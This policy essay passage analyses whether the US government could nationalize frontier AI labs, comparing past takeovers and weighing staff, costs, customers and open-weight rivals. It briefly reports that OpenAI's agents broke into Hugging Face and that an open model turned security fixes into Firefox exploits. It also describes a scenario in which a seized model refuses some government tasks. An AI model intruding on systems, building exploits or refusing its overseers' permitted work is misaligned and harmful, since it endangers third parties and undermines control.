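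The Navy and RCA thought of radio as a way to send messages to ships and across oceans, and neither expected broadcasting to the public to take off. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, and RCA could not meet the demand. It sued smaller manufacturers for infringing its patents, which caused enough resentment that the House ordered an investigation. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1930, and General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their stakes in RCA in the 1932 settlement.

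Congress eventually gave the Navy part of what it wanted in the Radio Act of 1927, which restricted foreign ownership of stations. *Liberating American Communications* (2004), an archival study, finds that these restrictions came from the Navy's campaign against British dominance and had more to do with telegraphy than with broadcasting.

Broadcasting would probably have started later under a Navy monopoly, and perhaps in another country. The bill concerned commercial messages, and the Navy might have tolerated other uses. But the first regular broadcasts in the United States grew out of an amateur station run by a Westinghouse engineer, and the Navy's first draft of the bill made no provision for amateurs.

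### Britain buys its telegraphs

By the 1860s British merchants and newspapers were complaining that the private telegraph companies charged too much and ignored small towns. Frank Scudamore, a Post Office official, proposed that the state buy the companies and run the telegraph through post offices. Parliament authorised the purchase in 1868 and gave the Post Office a monopoly on inland telegrams the following year.

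Scudamore first estimated the cost at about £2.5 million, including improvements. The telegraph companies opposed him until the government offered them twenty years' worth of their recent annual profits, plus something for future growth. The offer sharply raised their share prices, and they received nearly £6 million between them. The Post Office then had to compensate railway companies that had rights over telegraph lines along their tracks, and it spent more on new lines than Scudamore had expected. The total passed £10 million, roughly four times his first estimate.

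The Post Office took over the telegraph network in early 1870 and charged one shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country. After some chaotic months, the service was cheaper and reached far more places. The number of telegrams roughly tripled within six years, to about 20 million. The service soon stopped earning enough to cover the interest on the purchase, partly because Parliament had promised newspapers very low rates. The economist William Stanley Jevons, who had supported the purchase, criticised the results in 1875. The takeover had benefited shareholders and people who sent telegrams, but not taxpayers.

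The monopoly also spread to the telephone, which had not been invented when Parliament created the monopoly. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so private telephone companies needed a licence from the Post Office. Officials had a large public investment in telegraphs to protect, and for years they limited where the companies could operate. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the telephone in Britain. The Post Office bought out the main private company in 1912, and the state ran most of the network until it sold British Telecom in 1984.

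### Rubber plants the government built and sold

In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations in South-East Asia that supplied about nine-tenths of American rubber. Oil and tyre companies knew how to make synthetic rubber, partly from German research, but they had built very little capacity because natural rubber was cheaper. The federal government paid about $700 million for about fifty plants, and the companies shared their patents and ran the plants under contract. American production of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945.

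The government owned the synthetic rubber plants and private companies ran them, almost the same arrangement as at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Congress nevertheless decided in 1953 to sell the plants, and in 1955 private buyers paid about $285 million for most of those the government still owned. The buyers had to keep them available for a national emergency. The operators already knew the business, tyres had an enormous civilian market, and the rubber could not be made into a bomb.

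After the war, Congress kept one industry the state had built and sold another, which is a good reason to doubt that government ownership alone would have preserved the nuclear monopoly.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Legal basis | What the state took | What owners got | Service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | Army spending law of 1916; Federal Control Act of 1918 | Control of most lines, without title | Rent of about $900 million a year | Less congestion; federal loss of about $1.1 billion | Returned to owners |
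| US telephone and telegraph, 1918–1919 | Joint resolution of July 1918 | Control of the networks, without title | Contract payments covering AT&T's interest and dividends | Higher charges, a major strike, federal loss of roughly $13 million | Returned after one year |
| US radio, 1917–1920 | Radio Act of 1912; purchases from 1918 | Control of all stations, then title to most coastal ones | $1.6 million for Federal Telegraph's stations; a separate sale by Marconi | Better long-distance service | Congress refused a monopoly; private firms returned |
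| British telegraphs, from 1870 | Acts of 1868 and 1869 | Full ownership and a monopoly | Nearly £6 million for the companies | Cheaper and wider, but unprofitable | State-run for over a century |
| US synthetic rubber, 1942–1955 | Wartime spending powers | Nothing; the government built the plants | Fees for running the plants | Output up about a hundredfold | Sold for about $285 million |

All of these governments took control even though private firms had built the technology. Wilson took the railroads within days and the radio stations overnight, and the companies mostly cooperated because the law promised to pay them. Private origin mattered more afterwards, because the railroad and telephone companies still existed and could take their property back. Only Britain kept an industry that private firms had built, and it first paid the owners so generously that they stopped objecting.

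The United States seems to have a habit of leaving communications to private owners. *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977) describes a tendency to end government ownership as soon as possible, with the early telegraph and communications satellites as examples. Congress paid for Samuel Morse's first telegraph line in the 1840s but soon let it pass into private hands. If the United States nationalized AI, it would be going against this habit as well as against the companies.

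Five cases are too few to prove much. Three of them were wartime measures that Congress had meant to end, so their ending is weak evidence about a takeover meant to be permanent. The railroads, telephones and telegraphs were also networks of wire and track, in which a single operator could avoid a lot of duplication. Competing AI developers also duplicate each other's work, but a customer of one doesn't need a connection to the others.

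The older networks also changed much more slowly than AI does. The railroads were still much the same when they went back to their owners after 26 months, but an AI company could lose its entire competitive position in that time. Radio is the closest comparison for pace of change, because its main technology changed twice in about ten years and the government's plans were out of date almost as soon as it made them.

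### Thierer's reading of the history

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long written about communications regulation, uses such history to oppose nationalizing AI. In a 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. In his view, government ownership or central control of information technologies has harmed competition, innovation and free speech. He objects to partial stakes and profit-sharing on the same grounds.

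Thierer's examples come mostly from regulation. They include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares until Congress abolished it, and the federal rules on licences, prices and entry that long protected communications monopolies. He does not discuss the wartime takeovers or the British telegraph, so they are a fair test of his claim.

The British case supports him well. The state had paid too much for the telegraphs, so it had a reason to hold back telephones, and its monopoly gave it the power to do so. The Navy's radio bill also supports him, since it would have shut out amateurs just before they helped start broadcasting.

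His argument about speech is harder to test here. The government censored messages during the war, but it did not need to nationalize the companies to do so. Wilson gave the Army authority over telephone and telegraph lines for this purpose in April 1917, more than a year before the Post Office took over the companies. Censorship may still be easier for a government that also employs the managers.

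Thierer is less convincing when he suggests that government control makes a technology stagnate. Radio improved quickly under the Navy, and government pressure produced the patent pool that helped it. After the war a private company, RCA, restricted the sale of vacuum tubes and sued its competitors. Thierer could correctly answer that the Navy had helped to create RCA and wanted it to have a monopoly, and he condemns government-protected monopolies as firmly as state ownership. But then his objection is to protection from competition, which a government can give a private AI company without nationalizing anything, through exclusive contracts or licences that only the largest firms can get.

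## What a takeover would do to staff, capital and customers

When the Post Office took over the American telephone network in 1918, the same operators went on connecting calls over the same wires. A frontier AI developer would be harder to keep running because its models go out of date quickly. To stay useful to the government, it would have to keep producing new ones, which takes researchers, a great deal of compute, and customers to help pay for that compute. The Manhattan Project also needed scientists and money, but the government funded it and was its only customer.

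### What the researchers know

A government that seized an AI company would get its code, data and records, but not its staff's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and teams have not written down. The engineer jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that this knowledge makes up much of such a company's most valuable intellectual property.

The essay draws on its author's few years of technical work at a leading developer. According to the essay, nobody there has a reliable recipe for a better model. Researchers choose the settings for a training run partly by guesswork. An experiment may succeed for reasons no one can explain, and a disappointing run may need a long investigation. People who are good at this work are scarce and specialised, and those in the top 1 per cent may earn fifty times as much as those at the 75th percentile. The essay offers little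 evidence beyond its author's experience, but companies would be unlikely to pay such salaries if they could get the same knowledge from documents.

AI researchers can also leave easily. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival after they leave. Departing researchers aren't allowed to take documents, but they can start at a competitor the following week. Senior OpenAI employees who left because of disagreements about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and within about three years its models were competing with OpenAI's best.

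When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter within days threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. The employees had a financial motive, since they were about to sell some of their shares, and Microsoft had the compute they needed to continue their work. The same threat would be weaker if the government took over every leading American developer, because the staff would have nowhere comparable to go in the United States.

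Meta hired prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, some for tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard judged that it still had not caught up. This suggests that a company keeps at least some of its lead when a few top researchers leave. A government might therefore worry less about losing people to a rival, but replacing them could be hard, because Meta's experience also implies that much of the knowledge belongs to teams who are used to working together.

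### How a company could fall behind under pressure

The essay follows one company through a series of government demands, in an invented scenario that starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within about three months that model is no longer among the best, so the government demands the newest one. The newest model refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how the company trained it, so the government compels the company to train a version that will do them.

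After a takeover, the company would still deliver, but the work would take twice as long as usual. Employees wouldn't strike, but they would stop working late, write more formally, and spend more time protecting themselves from blame. Three or four senior people would then leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Their colleagues would have to take over systems they didn't build, which would slow research unrelated to the government.

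The company struggles to raise money from investors for the compute it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the compute contracts in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides employees into those with security clearances and those without. Some employees leave because their shares have lost value, and business customers switch to a faster-moving supplier when their contracts end. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

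The claim about investors already looks doubtful. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June, so its public quarrel with the Pentagon did not frighten them much. Seizure would be a far bigger threat, but investors apparently tolerate a good deal of political risk when revenue is growing quickly.

The staff slowdown is more believable, since no law can make people work as hard as before. But the scenario concerns one reluctant company whose competitors remain free of government control. If the government took over the whole American industry, no domestic rival could overtake it, although a foreign one still might. The essay also assumes the staff would resent the government. Some researchers at these companies think AI could kill everyone, and they might work more willingly for a state project that took the danger seriously than for a company racing its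 rivals.

### Foreign-born staff and security clearances

The developers do not generally publish their staff's nationalities, so the best figures cover AI researchers more widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) sampled more than 10,000 researchers with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 57 per cent had taken their first degrees in China and 13 per cent in the United States, where 34 per cent of the sample worked. Even if everyone with an American first degree had stayed in the country, about three-fifths of the researchers working there must have taken their first degrees abroad.

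Conference paper authors are only a proxy for the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, but other evidence points the same way. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 people who finished AI doctorates at top American universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had taken their first degrees abroad. Of the graduates from poorer Asian countries, nearly all from China and India, 51 per cent took their first job at a top AI employer, compared with 26 per cent of those with American first degrees. The study defines top employers loosely, including the bank Wells Fargo, and the graduates are now well into their careers. More recently, Meta named 11 researchers joining its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American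 research* (2025).

Immigrants also contributed to the field's earlier history. Lawfare reports that six of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer were born outside the United States, and IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) lists immigrants among the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens. A 1995 executive order lets agencies make an exception and give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a particular programme. Even for citizens, an investigation often takes months, and close relatives in China can make it harder to pass. Many foreign-born researchers have since become citizens, so a clearance rule would not exclude everyone in these figures. But it would exclude some immediately and leave others waiting, and cleared colleagues could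 no longer discuss part of the work with either group. In jhallard's view, interfering with researchers' visas could do more damage than seizing data centres.

State ownership might make hiring foreigners easier in one respect. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 skilled-worker visas a year. Universities and other research nonprofits are exempt from that limit, as Fry and Glennon note, and so are government research organisations. A state laboratory doing mostly unclassified work could therefore hire some foreigners whom a private company could not.

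It is unclear how many researchers would leave the country. An earlier study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was still good at keeping the top Chinese-born researchers already there, although more younger ones seemed to be staying in China. In 2025, about thirty researchers of Chinese origin worked in the United States for every American in China, down from 46 to one in 2022. But China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. So far China has had little success in recruiting people from abroad. A clearance rule that forced several hundred Chinese researchers out of their jobs would make that recruitment easier.

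The Manhattan Project showed that a secret program can employ foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Otto Frisch all worked at Los Alamos, and Fermi did not become an American citizen until July 1944. The Army accepted these men because it needed them and most had fled the governments it was fighting. It also accepted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A government that had just nationalized AI to keep it from China would probably accept Chinese researchers less readily than the Army accepted Italians.

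### How Los Alamos lost its staff

Scientists joined a secret state project in wartime, but recruiting for it was extremely difficult because most candidates already had important jobs, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory. Recruiters could explain the work only to candidates who were scientists, many of whom found the problem fascinating.

The attraction faded when the war ended. The laboratory's staff fell from a peak of 3,000 to close to a low of 1,000 by October 1945, according to *Los Alamos*. That date seems early for the staff as a whole, because many of the laboratory's soldiers had not yet been discharged. Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, say that 90 of the machine shops' 120 soldiers were still at work in January 1946. They also describe 150 people as about an eighth of the staff in 1946, which implies a staff of roughly 1,200. The laboratory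 therefore lost about three-fifths of its people, perhaps a little more.

The senior scientists left Los Alamos first. All eight heads of the wartime technical divisions, including Fermi and Bethe, had gone by 8 February 1946. Truslow and Smith write that technical work came "practically to a standstill" in the months after the war. The laboratory had a new bomb design that urgently needed testing, but it supplied two bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki for the July 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll because it knew they would work. Preparing even these occupied so many senior people that bomb engineering almost stopped.

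The staff had many reasons to leave. They had come to win a war that was now over. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa with poor housing, and in February 1946 its water pipes froze for weeks. Nobody knew whether Congress would keep it open. Norris Bradbury, the new director, planned for only about a third of the wartime staff, because civilians with families would need houses, whereas soldiers had slept in barracks. Universities and other laboratories also offered better pay until Bradbury obtained a higher salary scale in February 1946, because the Army's local office had treated a wartime salary guideline as a maximum.

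Los Alamos recovered as senior wartime staff took over its divisions and some of the scientists who had left returned as advisers. OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War* credits General Groves with improving the housing and moving some production work elsewhere so that the laboratory could concentrate on weapons development. The laboratory tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952.

The government could lose most of a year and still have the only atomic bombs, because the Soviet Union, the next country to test one, did not do so until August 1949. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead over Chinese AI developers at about seven months. A standstill as long as the one at Los Alamos would use up most or all of that lead. Most of the physicists who left Los Alamos went to universities, where they could not build bombs, but a departing AI researcher may be able to continue the same work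 for a competitor.

### Leaving the company in charge

The government could try to avoid an exodus by leaving the existing company in charge under contract, as it did at the nuclear plants in 1947. Researchers would keep their managers and colleagues and would not become civil servants, whose ordinary pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. This would avoid much of the disruption, and any serious plan for a takeover would probably include it.

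Keeping the same operator would not remove all of the risk of losing staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos before, during and after the postwar exodus of its staff. Federal law also caps how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, at about $650,000 in 2024. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, but officials would have to defend an exception for a $20 million salary to a congressional committee. Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares, and a company that the government owned outright would have none to offer.

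Money matters less to some researchers. Many are already rich, and OpenAI attracted excellent people when it was a nonprofit that could not offer them equity. At Los Alamos, scientists turned down higher offers because they liked the work or the surrounding countryside, or thought the nation needed them. A state AI project with large amounts of compute and a purpose its staff believed in might keep more people than its salaries alone would.

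### If AI does the research

These worries about staff depend on how much of the research people still do. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

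The companies made these measurements themselves, and both gain from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and people still supervise that work. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Writing code is evidently easier to automate than deciding which experiment to run, and that judgement is a large part of the tacit knowledge a government would want to keep.

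A takeover in 2028 might depend on fewer people than one in 2026. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is likely to break under pressure, jhallard argues, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government could therefore wait until more of the research is automated. In the essay, jhallard says this is in tension with the rest of the argument and does not claim to know how many people will remain essential.

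Automation could also make a badly run takeover more damaging. If AI speeds up research, a company that loses three months to reorganisation falls further behind than it would have before. The government would depend on the seized models for research, and in the essay's scenario a model refuses some of what the government asks. A laboratory with fewer people would need even more compute, so it might save on researchers but spend more on chips.

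### What the Treasury would have to keep paying

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic could cost about $2 trillion, and the government would then have to run them. Investors and lenders now cover the difference between what the companies earn and what they spend. If the government owned all the shares, the Treasury would have to cover that difference.

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A Reuters source put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in twelve months. The two figures total about $135 billion. The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, about half of it for defence.

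OpenAI's compute plans are even larger. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year over five years. The table shows how much the Treasury would have to add each year in either case, depending on how much of the $70 billion in revenue remained after the takeover.

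| Revenue kept | Shortfall if compute costs $120 billion a year | Shortfall if compute costs $175 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| All ($70 billion) | $50 billion | $105 billion |
| Three-quarters | $68 billion | $123 billion |
| Half | $85 billion | $140 billion |
| None | $120 billion | $175 billion |

These sums, each for one company and excluding salaries, range from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of all federal spending on research and development. The smallest is more than five times the National Science Foundation's budget.

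The example is rough. The compute bills will be lower than average in the early years and higher later, and OpenAI's revenue would probably grow if customers stayed. The government could renegotiate some contracts, and it would need less compute if it stopped serving the public, but cloud companies often charge for reserved capacity even when customers don't use it.

The country could afford this if Congress thought it essential. A shortfall of $105 billion is a little over a tenth of annual defence spending, and the government can borrow more cheaply than any AI company. Getting Congress to approve the money every year may be harder. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons furloughed about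 1,400 employees. A frontier AI developer that lost its funding for six weeks could fall noticeably behind.

The Treasury might also have to pay for data centres. Cloud companies build them partly because they expect OpenAI and Anthropic to rent capacity, and they would probably build fewer if they doubted that a state-owned lab would keep needing more. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than three times the federal research budget. Much of that spending serves their other businesses.

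### Customers who can leave

The leading AI companies increasingly employ people to find and help customers, whereas the Manhattan Project never had to sell its product. Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open jobs in a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Many of the new jobs were for technical staff who help businesses use AI.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least three-fifths of the users must live abroad. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The foreign share of revenue is probably smaller, because many of the biggest business customers are American, but foreign sales must still bring in many billions of dollars.

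Foreign customers give AI models confidential documents, computer code and private conversations. If the American government owned the supplier, a German manufacturer or a French ministry would in effect be sending that material to Washington. European courts struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance laws. In 2014, after disclosures about American spying, the German government ended a contract with the telephone company Verizon. Verizon was private, so a state-owned supplier would find it even harder to keep foreign customers.

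Foreign customers would also worry about losing access. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and argues that such interventions make open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. Companies can run these models on their own computers, where Washington cannot switch them off. The article does not report how many customers have moved to them.

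Losing users would also affect the quality of the models. In jhallard's account, users show a developer where its model fails, and the developer uses that information to train the next one. A state laboratory that served only soldiers and officials would see a narrower range of problems. The Los Alamos scientists didn't need feedback from daily use to improve the bomb.

The best argument that foreign customers would accept a state-run AI service is that billions of people already use the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the American military runs, including many in countries that do not trust the United States. However, a GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, while customers of an AI service send it their data. Europe and China still built their own satellite systems to avoid depending on GPS. Foreign buyers do sometimes accept state ownership, and a company owned by the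 French state runs Britain's nuclear power stations. But those stations are in Britain, under British regulators, while the weights of an American model would usually remain under American control.

The American nuclear monopoly began selling enriched uranium for foreign reactors in the 1950s, and for years it was almost the only supplier outside the Communist countries. By the early 1970s European governments had begun to build their own enrichment plants. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all its capacity, which gave customers another reason to look elsewhere. By the mid-1980s European suppliers had taken a large part of the market. This took more than a decade because enrichment plants are difficult to design and slow to build. Many AI customers could switch far sooner if another supplier has a model good enough for their work.

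## Whether a monopoly could hold against open research and foreign developers

A government that took over OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI businesses of Google, Meta and xAI would own the leading American developers, but it would have a monopoly only if nobody else could build or obtain models nearly as good. In August 1946 the United States had plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and it had a monopoly because no other country had made enough of either for a bomb. It lost that monopoly within three years, even though it still had the plants.

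### How long the nuclear monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, *Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, 2019). American intelligence had expected it much later. From July 1948, the CIA's analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, though they warned that such estimates were educated guesswork at best. According to the CIA's study of the failure, the forecast last appeared on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

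Congress had relied on secrecy and on control of material, but much of the secrecy came too late. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, a year before Congress passed the Act, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In August 1945 the Army also published a long official account of the project that showed foreign physicists which methods had worked. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. That seems plausible, because in 1951 its scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

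General Groves had tried to control the world's uranium. During the war he and the British set up a joint agency to buy it, and by the end of 1945 the agency controlled nearly all of the known output. Groves thought the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. Soviet prospectors then found ore in occupied eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Uranium had seemed scarce partly because few people had reason to look for it.

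Britain took a little longer, testing its bomb off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, began pressing Truman for cooperation in August 1945 but got little beyond reassuring words, according to History of Government's *What's the context* (2022). After the 1946 Act ended the sharing of nuclear information, a small group of ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the project. The Act gave the British government a strong reason to use what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos.

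The hydrogen bomb gave the United States another lead, this time of three years. The Americans tested their first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a true equivalent until November 1955. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the first Soviet thermonuclear test only nine months after the American one, but that test, in August 1953, was of a device with about one twenty-fifth of the American yield and a more limited design.

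The United States also kept a large advantage in numbers, with about 300 bombs at the end of 1950 against perhaps five for the Soviet Union. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Mark and Scher point out that there are no well-known reports of a terrorist group having one. Secrecy helped limit the spread, but the difficulty of producing fissile material probably mattered more. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor like those at Hanford, and its first one started up only in June 1948.

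### Published methods and open-weight models

AI companies published many of the important methods themselves. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish much less about how they train their best models. A government that seized these companies would therefore obtain some secrets, but it could not withdraw the earlier papers. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call the spread of AI since the transformer "rapid and irreversible" and expect attempts to lock up the knowledge to fail. Craig Martell was previously the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

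Some developers also give away open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, its researchers took the best open-weight model on each day and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated samples of the test results. This standard is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model needs a strictly higher score.

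Even six months may understate the gap. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests than closed companies do, and closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the private test WeirdML, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may supply degraded versions and so make the gap look larger. Four to eight months seems a fair summary.

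Hacking ability is more relevant to a government, and the estimates for it are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from November 2025. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most open models in 2025. CAISI, its American equivalent, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

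A model that is six months out of date can still do damage. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

If the government took over every closed American developer and stopped all sales, anyone could still download a model about as good as the ones those companies had been selling half a year earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because nobody controls access to them. As of mid-2026, American policy barely addressed this problem. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier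 on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Open models also have defensive uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

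The gap could widen after a takeover. Developers can train a model partly on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, and in January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. A state monopoly that served only officials would make distillation much harder, but it would also lose its paying customers.

### Developers in China, France and London

China has the strongest group of developers outside the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released with open weights in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, have been close behind or ahead at different times. Losing their American competitors would not stop any of these developers.

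The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models. It has usually been behind the American and Chinese leaders, so it does not threaten a monopoly by itself. But its three founders worked for Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris before starting the company in 2023, and they used what they had learned there. A takeover that drove researchers away could help create more companies like it.

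Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Epoch AI's table lists it as American, presumably because Alphabet owns it. If the US government took control of it, British ministers could probably object under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block or unwind a change of control in sensitive industries, including AI. Even if they agreed, many of its researchers live in Britain and could join a British company or state laboratory.

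American law could do little about any of this. Section 5(a)(3)(C) of the 1946 Act banned the production of fissionable material abroad, even by foreign governments. On a literal reading, the British government broke American law when it made plutonium in Cumberland, but in practice American courts could not have enforced the ban against it.

The clause did matter for American people and companies. Congress can regulate what its citizens do abroad, and in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American living in Paris who had ignored a subpoena. A similar rule for AI could forbid Americans to train frontier models in other countries, and the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" might also cover investing in or advising a foreign developer. In a modern precedent, American citizens and residents have needed a licence since October 2022 to support some kinds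 of advanced chip production in China, and some have left Chinese firms as a result.

Such a rule would not cover a French researcher at Mistral or a Chinese researcher at DeepSeek. It also would not cover a foreign researcher who left OpenAI and went home, unless the United States could later take that person into custody. Extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and China and France would have no reason to criminalize it.

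### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

Congress also tried to control the knowledge itself through the Act's category of restricted data. Information ordinarily becomes a government secret when an official classifies it, usually in a document the government produced or controls, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private research, so lawyers call it "born secret".

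The 1946 Act also did not require proof that a person wanted to harm the country. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with "reason to believe" that someone would use it to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, could go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutions have still been rare. A trial may force the government to confirm or reveal the secret it is trying to protect. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act even when the leaked material includes nuclear data.

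The one direct test of the rule against a publisher came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal court to block publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data even if Morland had used only unclassified sources.

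Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home by following the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed the temporary loss of some of the magazine's freedom of speech if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. While the magazine appealed, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen set out similar information in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter in September, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

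Warren's injunction lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was constitutional. It applied to a magazine that had to print and mail its copies. Someone who developed a new method for training AI models could post it online that evening, and people in a dozen countries could have copies before a judge had read the government's request.

Secrecy can work better when only a few scientists have to keep it. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American group was small, and most of its members feared a German bomb. AI researchers are far more numerous, work in competing countries and disagree about the danger.

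### What the First Amendment would protect

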